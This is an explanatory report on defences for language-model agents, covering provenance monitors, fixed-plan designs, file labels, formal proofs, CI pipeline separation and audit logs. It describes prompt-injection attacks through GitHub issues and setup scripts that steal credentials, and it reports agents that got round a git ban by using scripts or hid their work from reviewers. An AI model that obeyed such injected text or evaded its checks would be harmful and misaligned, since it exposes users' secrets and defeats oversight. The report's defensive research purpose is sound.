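FORGE's results on AgentDojo show the drawback of this caution. Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies. The first, from an earlier system called FIDES, blocks any consequential action once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. The second checks, for each action, whether the user asked for its effect and whether its destination or target came from an acceptable source. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and the harness repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. The researchers ran each configuration through five rounds of 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks.

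| Defence added to the repeated request | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A list of permitted tools that a model picks for each request | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with labels on the whole context | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE with rules on each action's provenance | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

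The two FORGE policies stopped attacks about equally well, but the first blocked about 60% of the harmless tasks that the agent could otherwise complete, and the second about 25%. Many companies would find even the second figure too high. The list of permitted tools is a much simpler defence. It stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and blocked about 12% of the harmless tasks. The best option depends on what the 3.1% of attacks that still succeeded could do. For a tool that can only look up delivery times, the list may be enough.

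AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent merely attempts the harmful calls. Counting an attack as a failure when FORGE blocked all of those calls lowers the success rates for the two policies to 0.3% and 0.2%. The remaining successes all involved the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check. The attacks in the test were fixed in advance, so it doesn't show what an attacker who studies the policy could achieve.

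### A push that waits for three scans

The same kind of graph can enforce the order of steps in programming work. Palumbo and colleagues connected FORGE to the coding agent in Microsoft's VS Code Copilot Chat, which can edit files, run commands and *push*, meaning upload its commits to a shared repository. Their policy blocks a push until it meets three conditions:

- After every edit, a secret scan has passed.
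- After every edit to the list of outside libraries, a dependency scan has passed.
- After every edit, a static analysis has passed.

A scan that ran before an edit doesn't count for that edit, so the agent can't meet the scan requirement first and then change the code.

In the demonstration, a user asks for a search function in a small web service. The agent builds a database query by joining pieces of text, the same mistake that O'Brien's apostrophe exposed. The project's tests pass because none of them uses hostile input, and the agent tries to push. The monitor searches backwards through the graph, finds an edit with no passing analysis after it, blocks the command and reports which scan is missing. The agent runs the analyser, which reports the flaw, and then rewrites the query with parameters. It reruns the analysis and runs the secret scan. Both pass, and the push goes through.

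The agent never had to notice its own mistake. A second rule blocks further edits once the changes without a passing analysis exceed 1,000 lines, which makes the agent scan earlier. Flaws are then easier to trace and repair because the agent has built less on top of them, though the final push is no safer. The case is a demonstration, and the paper reports no success rate for it.

### Did the scanner read the code that was pushed?

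The published rule uses the order of scans and edits in the graph to establish that a passing scan followed every recorded edit. It does not compare hashes of the files or the commit, so it cannot establish that the scanner read exactly the code in the push.

The recorded events can differ from what actually happened, even without an attack. A formatting tool or a colleague may change a file without creating an edit event. The agent may run the scanner on one folder and then push the whole project, which the rule would allow because it doesn't check which files the scanner read. The rule also detects a push by the words "git push" in a command, so it would miss a script that pushes as one of its steps.

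The rule also depends on the scanner's report. FORGE reads the tool's actual output, so the agent can't satisfy the rule just by claiming that a scan has passed. But the published version accepts any report that contains the text "PASS", so a failed report that quotes a variable called PASSWORD would count as a pass unless the scanner's format prevents this.

A stricter version would run the scanners on the finished commit and have each return the commit's hash and, in a separate field, the verdict. The monitor would then compare that hash with the hash of the commit about to be pushed. Required checks on the repository server would still be useful as a second barrier. None of this helps if the scanner overlooks a flaw, which Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge. If it missed as much as Meta's CodeShield did in the test described earlier, about a fifth of insecure code would get through even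 if everything else worked perfectly.

### Fixing the plan before reading the data

FORGE checks each step after the model chooses it, whereas CaMeL, a design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, restricts which steps the model can choose. As Hempel and colleagues describe it, a privileged planner turns the user's task into a program, and a separate quarantined model handles untrusted data. That data can supply values to the program, but it can't add steps.

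For the shop, a trusted plan might be to look up the order, ask the quarantined model whether the courier's note reports a loss, and draft a reply based on the answer. If the note contains an instruction to send a customer list, the list isn't sent, because the plan has no step for sending one. But a false report of a loss would still produce the wrong answer, so a plan that ended in a refund would still need the refund gate.

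Hempel and colleagues ran CaMeL and their own system, KAIROS, on 97 AgentDojo tasks and 629 injection cases with OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| KAIROS without deferral | About the same as KAIROS | 42.7% | 34.7% |

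CaMeL stopped almost every attack but completed fewer than half of the harmless tasks. Its developers report that it also used nearly three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent. A fixed plan works best when somebody can list the steps in advance. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of their test on open-ended tasks, where the agent has to keep planning as it learns more. CaMeL's results can't be compared directly with FORGE's, because the two studies used different models and attacks.

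### Holding an action until more is known

The last row of that table shows what happens when KAIROS must refuse any action its policy can't approve. The full system can also hold the action and let the agent continue.

In Hempel and colleagues' example, an agent follows an outside guide to set up a project, and one step is to install a script that runs before each commit. Such scripts are common, so refusing them all would block ordinary work. KAIROS writes the script to a temporary copy of the files that only the agent can see. When the agent later commits, the script runs and tries to send out a private key. The policy refuses that request, and because of this attempt KAIROS discards the script before it reaches the real project.

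The system can also hold a network request and give the agent a placeholder reply. This doesn't work when the agent needs the real answer, for instance to read a web page, so KAIROS has to decide whether to allow those requests before sending them. A person or a second language model makes the decisions that the policy leaves open, but the second model can never release an action that an explicit rule forbids. In the AgentDojo test, the policy by itself approved 83% of actions in harmless runs, and the second model, also GPT-4.1, wrongly refused only one of the rest.

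Holding actions doubled the number of harmless tasks completed compared with the version that refuses everything uncertain, with no measurable increase in successful attacks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks and 560 injection cases, attack success was 1.7%, compared with a published 37.8% for an undefended agent, but the share of tasks completed under attack was also lower, at 37.1% compared with 55.5%. Later steps often needed something that KAIROS was still holding. Tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their usefulness, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

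The second model also reads untrusted text and can be fooled by it. On a third benchmark of 389 cases, an attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds, and 8.8% succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the second model treated the document's instructions as the user's own. The attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked, so one with more information might succeed more often.

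All three benchmarks simulated their tools in memory, and an adapter replaced the virtual machine that normally encloses the agent. The results therefore test KAIROS's decisions but not its isolation. Hempel and colleagues also ran each configuration only once.

### Labels that stay with a file

A long task can move data through many files, so a monitor that judges each command separately will lose track of it. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that uploads a harmless status report, overwrites it with a confidential list of servers, and then uploads the file again. The first upload should succeed and the second should fail, although the two commands are identical.

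Tether attaches labels to the files themselves. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and translates them into eleven kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload. Tether applies the changes to the real files only if the policy permits every action. Copying the server list into the report also passes on the list's label, so the policy blocks the second upload.

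The researchers wrote the policy's 24 rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and proved seven properties of the policy. One is that an agent that starts without secret data in its context never gets any through permitted actions. The proofs cover sequences of actions of any length, which testing cannot do.

They then replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. For comparison, they gave the same policy to Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command.

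| Benchmark | Monitor | Harmful runs stopped | Harmless runs wrongly stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode with the policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode with the policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

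Tether's perfect score covers only runs whose every action Tether could trace and model, which excluded those that relied on background processes or databases. The 199 harmful runs on the first benchmark came from only four kinds of harmful task, so they amount to far fewer than 199 independent attacks. The researchers also refined the policy by running it on benchmark traces until it no longer blocked too much harmless work, so the false-alarm rates would probably be higher on new tasks.

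Of the 74 false alarms, 50 involved unrequested edits to protected files, which an operator might want to know about. Another 17 came from commands such as a text search through every folder. The search opened secret files, so Tether treated the agent as having read them and blocked further actions. System calls don't show whether the agent used anything in those files.

The proofs cover the rules but assume that system calls are translated correctly into actions, so they would not reveal errors in the translation. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation by having another model try to get past Tether on ten tasks. In the first version, 40% of the attacks succeeded, partly because the translation missed some ways in which two file names can refer to the same data. After two rounds of repairs, none succeeded.

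### What a proof can guarantee

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a more general result for a whole class of agents, whatever instructions the attacker plants. It compares an agent with a hypothetical one that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is *relatively secure* if the hypothetical one has all the same leaks.

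This definition allows disclosures that are part of the job. Suppose an assistant sends its user's free times to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that obtains those times adds no leak, because an ordinary request would have obtained them too. An injection that obtains a password-reset code does add a leak, because the twin would never send one.

Dongol's main defence is a *fence*. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call. He proves that every fixed plan with such a fence is relatively secure. The program Isabelle/HOL checked the proofs, which run to about 31,600 lines including the examples.

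The theorem applies only when each injected instruction can trigger just one call and the model obeys on a schedule that doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers. It assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing, and it doesn't count a difference in the number of messages as a leak. The running system must also satisfy seven assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires |
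| --- | --- |
| Trusted execution | Ordinary code runs the plan, so the model can't skip or alter a step |
| Complete mediation | Every tool call and untrusted read goes through the monitor, one at a time |
| Mediated reads | Untrusted text reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the read |
| Silent denials | A refused request has no effect that the attacker can see |
| Limited observation | The attacker can't watch internal steps, so displaying a reply must not load an image from the attacker's server |
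| Fresh sessions | A new session erases everything that the model kept from untrusted text |
| Trusted channels | The attacker can't write to any source that the plan trusts, so a calendar that accepts outside invitations doesn't count as a trusted source |

The theorem doesn't apply to the shop's current support assistant, because the model chooses the tool calls. Even if the shop rebuilt the assistant around a fixed plan, the theorem would cover only leaks. Dongol excludes injections that make an agent act without revealing anything, and a wrongful refund could be one. A fence around the refund tool would prevent it, but the assistant reads a ticket before it does anything else, so it could never issue a refund. The definition doesn't measure this loss, because the twin runs under the same monitor and loses the tool too. Even a monitor that refused every call would be relatively secure,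 so the shop has to measure usefulness separately.

An employee's approval could let the assistant use a tool after reading untrusted text. Dongol's examples show why the approval should cover the exact content of the call. If the employee approves the next email, whatever it says, an injected instruction can use that approval to send private data before the planned reply goes out. If the employee approves the exact text, an injected call gets through only if it would send that same text, though an attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data happened to match the reply. In the shop, the employee should therefore approve a refund of 40 euros for order 1182 to the original card, and the gate should reject any call that differs.

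Dongol himself points out a weakness in the definition. Suppose the normal task lets a stranger guess a code and tells them only whether the guess is right. An injection that reveals the whole code still counts as relatively secure, because for any two codes, some guess would have told them apart. He offers a stricter definition that excludes such cases.

### What correct enforcement leaves open

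A monitor enforces a mistaken policy as reliably as a good one. FORGE's airline rules, for instance, require the customer's confirmation before the agent changes a booking, but the confirmation may appear anywhere in the earlier conversation and isn't tied to a particular reservation. A customer who agrees to one change therefore also satisfies that rule for the next. Palumbo and colleagues can use a language model to translate written policies into rules, but they warn that the translation may omit or distort a condition. They recommend checking that every written requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the text. Proofs like Tether's can reveal further mistakes, but they cover only the properties that someone has stated.

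An action can also comply with a sensible policy and still do harm. Sistla and colleagues give the example of an agent writing malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit. They estimate that 28.2% of runs on one of their benchmarks and 22.1% on the other can only be judged by reading the content, although it isn't entirely clear which set of runs these are percentages of. The shop has the same problem when a customer says the working kettle is broken, because provenance shows that the claim came from the customer but not whether it is true.

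These rules also don't cover what the assistant tells people. Hempel and colleagues exclude harm caused by the text of a reply from their scope, and the attacks that still succeeded against FORGE on AgentDojo affected only the final answer. The assistant could tell a customer that a faulty kettle is safe to use, and no rule on refunds or secret data would apply. A false summary can also lead to an action that the rules would have stopped. If the assistant tells an employee that the courier has confirmed a loss, the employee may approve the refund on the managers' page. That page should therefore show the courier's own record next to the summary.

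## What changes when the pipeline itself runs language-model agents?

So far, the model has been used at the shop's help desk, while the pipeline has consisted of ordinary scanners and scripts. Many teams now also run agents inside the pipeline to sort bug reports, review changes and write fixes. One product for this, GitHub Agentic Workflows, entered public preview in June 2026, according to GitHub's *actions Archives*.

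Suppose the shop publishes the source code of its order-lookup tool so that other shops can use it. Anyone can open an *issue*, a bug report or request on the repository's page, or submit a pull request. The shop's agent reads these on a *runner*, the machine that carries out a pipeline job. The runner may also hold a key for the model provider, a token that can change the repository, and permission to publish a release. Someone who misleads this agent could therefore get it to rewrite the refund gate, whereas misleading the help-desk assistant might only produce a wrong refund.

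The agent acts as a check when it reviews a change and as a contributor when it writes one. Attackers can target it in both roles, because strangers write much of what it reads.

### The flaws disclosed in August 2026

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Novee Security presented flaws in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that text in a public GitHub issue could let an attacker steal credentials or change a repository, and that more than 100 public repositories had similar settings. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports that Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee, tested the agents on the vendors' own repositories with the vendors' default settings.

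The vendors fixed the flaws before Novee published them, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* warns that organisations with similar default configurations may still be at risk. Anthropic needed several patches because Meged kept finding new problems after each one. Google's advisory carried the maximum severity score, 10.0. Meged notes that Google described its fix as an update to the trust model, an approach he prefers to treating each finding as an isolated bug. Novee builds automated security testing and benefits from attention to such flaws, but the patches suggest the vendors took them seriously.

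According to Meged, the weakness was in the harness, and prompt injection was only the way to exploit it. The harness was built on several decisions about what to trust, which were each reasonable alone but harmful in combination. A better injection detector would stop some attempts but leave that combination in place. Keeping strangers' text and valuable credentials in separate jobs is safer.

### Sorting issues without handing over the keys

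The shop could let an agent sort issues as follows.

1. A new issue starts a job on a fresh runner that holds no secrets. The job can read the repository but not change it. It can connect only to the model gateway, which adds the provider's key. The agent reads the issue and writes a small file with a suggested label and, if the problem looks familiar, the number of an earlier issue.
2. A second job starts on another fresh runner. It has a token that can edit issues but no language model. It receives the agent's file as data, loads its own code from the main branch, and shares no folder with the first job.
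3. Fixed code in the second job validates the file and edits the issue only if every condition holds.
4. A named person must approve any change to the definition of either job.

The validation in step 3 might look like this.

```
apply(result, event):
    require size(result) <= 1000 bytes
    require fields(result) == ["label", "duplicate_of"]
    require result.label in ["bug", "question", "feature"]
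    require result.duplicate_of is empty
         or issue_exists(result.duplicate_of)

    set_label(event.issue, result.label)
    if result.duplicate_of is not empty:
        link(event.issue, result.duplicate_of)
```

To decide which issue to edit, the code uses the repository server's record of the event, not the agent's file, just as the refund gate takes the customer's identity from the login. A misled agent can still choose the wrong label or link the wrong issue, but it can't publish a release.

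Each step serves one of Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor.

| Step | Condition | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's job has no secrets | Always invoked | The agent can change the repository only through the validator |
| The result passes as data to a separate runner | Tamper-proof | The agent can't alter the program that judges its output |
| Fixed code validates the result | Small enough to verify | A few comparisons with short lists are easy to test |
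| A person approves pipeline changes | Tamper-proof | Neither a stranger nor the agent can loosen the validator beforehand |

The separation fails if the first agent also writes a free-text summary and the shop gives that summary to a second agent that can edit the repository, because the second agent would then be reading the stranger's text indirectly. Mynavi News relays similar advice that stages should share no writable workspace and that files generated by a workflow should remain untrusted until something explicitly validates them.

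An agent that writes fixes needs more freedom, because no short list can describe every acceptable patch. A deterministic script can still restrict which folders the patch may change and then open the pull request. Because the patch may contain anything, the tests must also run without secrets, and a person should read the patch before it is merged. GitHub requires a person to approve pipeline runs on pull requests from its own automation account.

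### What GitHub enforces and what it has planned

The repository server can enforce parts of this separation. GitHub has two main ways to start a job when a pull request arrives. The ordinary one gives an outsider's pull request no secrets and no write access. The other, `pull_request_target`, gives the job the repository's token and access to its secrets, according to GitHub's guide. This access is useful for tasks such as labelling, but dangerous if the job also runs code from the pull request.

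Since 18 June 2026, the standard step that copies code onto a runner has refused by default to fetch an outsider's code in such a job (The Hacker News, 2026). GitHub (2026) states that this does not cover every way such code can arrive. Jobs also often save files in a cache for later jobs. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a job that an outsider can trigger can now read the main branch's cache but not write to it, so it can't use that cache to pass files to a trusted job.

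GitHub also has a default policy against `pull_request_target` in public repositories that have no policy of their own. For now, GitHub only records which jobs the policy would block, and it plans to start enforcing the policy on 2 December 2026. A team can set a stricter policy using rules that GitHub (2026) announced in June. The rules specify which people and events may start a job, so a team can let someone contribute code without letting them run the pipeline.

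A team can restrict secrets to jobs on certain branches, but this protects the secrets only if the server checks the right branch. According to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), GitHub now applies these rules to the reference under which the job runs, rather than the branch that the pull request came from.

In March, GitHub (2026) published a roadmap that included two further controls. The first would tie each secret to a particular branch or workflow, so that a modified workflow would not receive it. GitHub planned a public preview within three to six months, or by late September. The second would separate the right to manage secrets from the right to edit code.

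The second is a firewall for outgoing traffic, with a preview planned between late September and late December. It would run outside the runner's virtual machine, so even an attacker with full control of the runner couldn't change it. When the roadmap came out, GitHub's own runners let jobs connect to any address. Where the firewall isn't available, the shop can run its agent on its own machines behind its own firewall.

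### YUL, a hook for outdated libraries

Separating the jobs limits the damage a misled agent can do, and a hook in the harness can correct an agent's mistakes while it works. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) presents such a hook for libraries. Coding agents often specify the library version that was current when their training data ended, which may have flaws that a later release fixed.

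YUL intercepts each change to a *manifest*, the file that lists a project's libraries, before the change reaches the disk. It looks up each library in the public registry and blocks the change if the library doesn't exist or if the manifest entry excludes the latest release. It then returns the correct version so the agent can try again. For example, it rejects version 1.26.4 of the Python library numpy when the latest is 2.5.4, and it rejects an invented package called numpyfast. The check is rule-based because its verdict depends only on the manifest and the registry.

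The researchers wrote 60 tasks for six package systems. In each task, they requested a feature without mentioning a library. Two agents attempted every task three times with the hook and three times without it. The researchers left out runs in which the agent never used the expected library.

| | Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outdated version, no hook | 42 of 146 runs (29%) | 54 of 139 runs (39%) |
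| Of these, in GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Of these, in Maven, a Java system | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Outdated attempts corrected to the latest version with the hook | 39 of 42 (93%) | 52 of 54 (96%) |
| The same, excluding GitHub Actions | 10 of 13 (77%) | 25 of 25 |

GitHub Actions, which are ready-made components for pipeline jobs, have no standard command for looking up the latest version, so both agents relied on memory. In the four systems other than GitHub Actions and Maven, such commands kept outdated versions rare. The 30 runs per system are three repeats of ten tasks, so they provide less evidence than 30 different tasks would.

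Every GitHub Actions run without the hook also used a movable version tag, which can later point to different code. YUL replaced these tags with the hash of a specific release. GitHub (2025) also lets administrators enforce part of this on the server, by failing any workflow that uses a component without a full hash. That rule would have rejected all 60 runs, but unlike YUL, it would accept the hash of an outdated release.

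Two of YUL's five failures were skipped checks, although Sharma and colleagues describe it as a guarantee. In both, the hook did not parse the part of the manifest that contained the library. In a third failure, the agent had deliberately chosen an older version for compatibility. YUL also can't fully read a manifest that is itself a program. The shop should therefore use manifests with a fixed format and repeat the check on the server.

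In the other two failures, DeepSeek treated YUL's message as a prompt injection. Its reasoning mentioned this possibility in 11 runs, although it often accepted the correction after checking. OpenCode had returned the message as an error from the file tool, without identifying it as coming from a hook. Claude Code labels hook messages, and its system prompt tells the model to treat them as coming from the user. That works better for corrections, but it gives the hook's message more authority than an ordinary tool result. The message should therefore contain only fixed wording, package names and version numbers, and no descriptions copied from a registry.

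The newest version is also not always the safest. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, warn that a trustworthy library can become malicious in a minor upgrade. Some teams wait several days before adopting a new release, whereas YUL requires it immediately. The shop could instead require the newest release that is at least a week old, except for urgent security fixes.

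### Who can edit the hook

Managed settings protect a hook from an agent that can edit the developer's settings. In a pipeline, only the people who build the runner's image should be able to change the managed settings. If a file in the repository defines the hook instead, anyone can change the hook if the harness loads their version of the file. That could include the author of a pull request.

*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes as a general rule that the policy, the risk level and the accepted task must all come from a place where the author of the proposed change has no write access. In a pipeline, that means managed settings or a copy of the file from the main branch, with an owner outside the team that runs the agent. Koch reviewed products and found hooks in OpenHands, Codex, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf, so the same question arises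 with most popular coding agents.

### Terok: letting the agent run freely inside a container

Hooks check individual actions. Vyskočil and colleagues prefer to let the agent do anything inside a *container*, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. They argue that developers who must approve every command eventually allow everything, and that agents find ways around lists of forbidden commands. They note that some agents reportedly evaded a ban on the `git` command by calling the same functions from a script. They also don't think adding a second model to watch the first solves the problem, because an attacker who can trick one model may be able to trick two.

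Terok, an open-source system, began as little more than a container. Its developers soon found that this wasn't enough and added three other protections.

- A firewall blocks outgoing connections except to approved hosts.
- A vault keeps credentials outside the container, and a proxy inserts them into approved traffic.
- A separate copy of the repository receives the agent's commits and holds them until a person forwards them to the real one.

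All of this runs outside the container, where the agent can't change it. Terok trusts the host machine, its kernel and the container software, so it doesn't cover escapes from the container. An experimental mode replaces the container with a small virtual machine for stronger isolation.

Terok and YUL protect against different mistakes. YUL detects outdated versions but can miss a declaration it doesn't parse. Terok doesn't need to parse anything, because everything the agent commits ends up in the separate copy. But it doesn't identify which commits contain an outdated or malicious library. A person has to spot these, and Vyskočil and colleagues admit that this is hard when an agent hides its work. The firewall also prompts the user about unlisted hosts through desktop notifications, and users may tire of these as they do of approving commands.

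The paper presents no measurements, so it doesn't show how often Terok stops an attack or how much work it adds. Terok targets developers' own machines, but the design suits a pipeline too. The separate repository does the same job as the validator between the two jobs that sort issues, except that a person makes the decision. It could be combined with a hook like YUL, or with a rule like FORGE's that blocks a push until the scans pass.

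### When agents change deployment files

These arrangements all rely on a person to approve changes to the pipeline. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) studied 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025, all from public repositories with more than 100 stars. About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed both application code and *deployment files*, which define how a project builds, tests and runs its software. More than 70% of those changed the pipeline itself.

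The researchers compared these pull requests with similar ones that changed application files but no deployment files. The table below shows the share that developers merged without any recorded review or comment from a person other than the author.

| Author and dataset | Pairs compared | Without deployment files | With deployment files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents, AIDev v5 | 687 | 47.2% | 43.1% |
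| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | 80 | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| People, MOSAIC-3M | 79 | 21.5% | 19.0% |

Changes to deployment files didn't reliably get more scrutiny. The unreviewed share fell slightly in one dataset and rose in the other, though with only 80 pairs, the rise could be due to chance. The agents' unreviewed pull requests typically merged within about half an hour.

The lack of a recorded review doesn't prove that nobody read the change, since a developer may have read an agent's work closely before merging it without leaving a comment. However, other research has found developers merging agents' changes after failed or missing checks. To test whether project members were simply approving their own agents' work, Soualhi and Suleiman looked separately at contributors with no formal connection to the project. Other people reviewed 82.7% of the human-written pull requests in this group, but only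 63.6% of the agent-written ones. After adjusting for size and other factors, the paper reports 63.7% lower odds of review for agent-written pull requests. This figure looks larger than the 19-percentage-point gap because it is a relative change in odds.

The data covers only merged pull requests, so it doesn't show how many dangerous changes reviewers rejected. One dataset lost nearly all of Claude Code's pull requests because GitHub's interface omitted their file lists. The agents of mid-2025 were much less capable than today's, and teams may have changed their habits since.

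Unreviewed changes matter most when a pull request alters the workflow that tests it, because the altered workflow may be less strict. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend a CODEOWNERS file, which assigns parts of a repository to named people, and a server rule that requires those people's approval. They also recommend switching off automatic merging for changes to those parts.

Such a rule would not affect most agent work, because only about 9% to 10% of the agents' pull requests in the study changed deployment files, including those that changed nothing else. For the shop, the list should also include the system prompt, the hook settings and the refund gate.

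### A model as the security reviewer

A model could review every change, including the 90% that no rule assigns to a named person, and it can notice flaws that no rule covers. But in Weng and colleagues' study of agent programs, only about one in fifteen of the gaps that models identified mattered for a path to harm.

This makes a model a useful source of leads but a poor automatic gate, because most of its objections would have blocked changes with no known security effect. The study doesn't show how many flaws the models missed. In Sistla and colleagues' tests on agents' commands, the model reviewer let through 1% to 18% of harmful runs, depending on the benchmark. Neither study tested a model as a reviewer of pull requests, so the figures are only a rough guide to how well one would do that job.

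Koch raises a separate objection that would apply even to an accurate model. A required second approval is meant to come from someone independent of the author. Koch writes that a review in a fresh session can reduce confirmation bias but doesn't provide organisational independence. His design therefore doesn't accept a model's review as evidence of independence, just as it doesn't accept a unit test as evidence of human approval. It also doesn't let a passing result cancel a failing one for the same claim.

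How a team combines the verdicts of a rule-based scanner and a model reviewer can matter more than the quality of the model. Suppose 100 pull requests each contain a flaw. The scanner detects 79 of the flaws, and the model detects 63 of those 79 and 8 of the 21 that the scanner misses.

| How the shop uses the model | Flawed changes stopped | If the change misleads the model every time |
| --- | --- | --- |
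| Not at all | 79 | 79 |
| Either the scanner or the model can block a merge | 87 | 79 |
| The model's verdict is final | 71 | 0 |

The figures are invented, but the last column doesn't depend on how good the model normally is. Misleading the model is enough to get an attacker past the scanner if the model's approval can overrule the scanner, but it doesn't help if the model can only add objections. The shop can enforce the second, safer arrangement by letting the agent's account post comments and failing checks while the server ignores its approvals. A person can dismiss a false objection from the model, but the scanner's result and the code owner's approval are still required.

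## How can an operator prove that the checks ran?

Suppose the shop's bank asks for proof that a guard model and the refund gate examined every refund paid in March. The shop can produce its policy, its settings and the signed release, but these only show which checks it set up. It needs separate evidence that the checks examined each refund, such as the one for order 1182, and further evidence that they were right to approve it.

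| Claim | Evidence | Whom the bank has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The shop configured the check | Settings, policy files and the signature on the release | Everyone who can change the running system afterwards |
| The check ran on this refund | A record from that moment that matches another organisation's record, or a signed attestation | Whoever wrote the records, or the maker of the hardware behind the signature |
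| The verdict was right | A second judgement by a person, and tests with known answers | The person's judgement, and the likeness of the tests to real tickets |

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's settings include an approval step, but they can't show whether someone approved every email in March, because they contain no record of any email.

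### One identifier in every log

To show that a check ran on a particular refund, the shop has to connect records from several systems. The gateway already logs each ticket under one identifier, and every later system can copy that identifier into its own log.

```
7f3a  gateway   ticket received
7f3a  guard     version 12, policy 7, verdict ALLOW
7f3a  gate      order 1182, 40 euros, verdict ALLOW
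7f3a  payment   order 1182, 40 euros, paid
```

A nightly script can then look for payments without two earlier approvals for the same order and amount, provided the log entries are detailed enough. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between logging an action and logging enough detail to reconstruct it. A payment entry without the amount would show that money moved, but not that the gate had approved that sum. According to Zhao, a draft internet standard on agent identity has a similar gap, because its minimum log fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient.

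Tamper-evident logs take little time and storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a measurement of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry. If the shop logged four entries for each of a million daily requests, it would store about 2 GB a day.

### Logs that pass verification and are still false

A common way to make a log tamper-evident is a *hash chain*, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. Changing an old entry breaks every later link. But someone who controls the whole log can rewrite it and recalculate the chain, or cut off the end. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on a screening system for genetic designs, points out that a shortened chain is still valid. The operator should therefore regularly deposit the latest hash and the number of entries with an outside party. Anything written since the last deposit can still disappear unnoticed,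 so *AuthGuard-R* suggests a deposit after every privileged action in high-risk systems.

A hash chain also can't reveal that an entry was false when it was written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, made a coding harness omit the model's reply from its log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in 14 others. The harness's hash chain passed verification all 28 times. Logs can lose entries even without tampering. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected a reply from the model and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

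Reading logs carefully doesn't reliably reveal whether they have been altered. When one item was altered in each of 115 logs, a majority of human readers flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. The model that best distinguished the two flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals.

Comparing the log with a second record, as Toyoda and colleagues did with the kernel's records, worked much better. Dai and colleagues kept their second record outside the harness, covering every message to and from the model, every process started and every file changed. Ordinary code then checked for anything that appeared in only one record. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. Since an operator could falsify the second record too, the researchers also obtained the model provider's copies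 of all 708 calls, and every copy matched.

These were short coding tasks in three harnesses, so the detection rate may not carry over to a help desk. But the method suits the shop, because the model provider and the payment provider already keep records that the shop can't edit. Few operators can rely on their harness to keep such records. Dai and colleagues used a language model to examine 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it.

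### Comparing the bill with the gateway's count

The model provider's bill is the simplest outside record. Suppose it lists 1,000,000 calls for March, while the gateway logged 985,000. That leaves 15,000 calls, or 1.5%, to explain.

Some of the difference may be harmless. The provider's month may end at midnight in another time zone, or the provider may have billed two attempts that the gateway logged as one. But some calls may have come from a script with an old key, and those would have skipped every check at the gateway. If the provider reports usage by key, the shop can find those calls quickly, because only the gateway should have a working key.

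The gap may also be larger than it looks. If the gateway's 985,000 entries include 10,000 tickets that the guard refused before they reached the provider, only 975,000 can match calls on the bill, and the true gap is 25,000. Entries for answers from the gateway's cache can make the gap look smaller in the same way, so the shop should count only the calls that the gateway forwarded.

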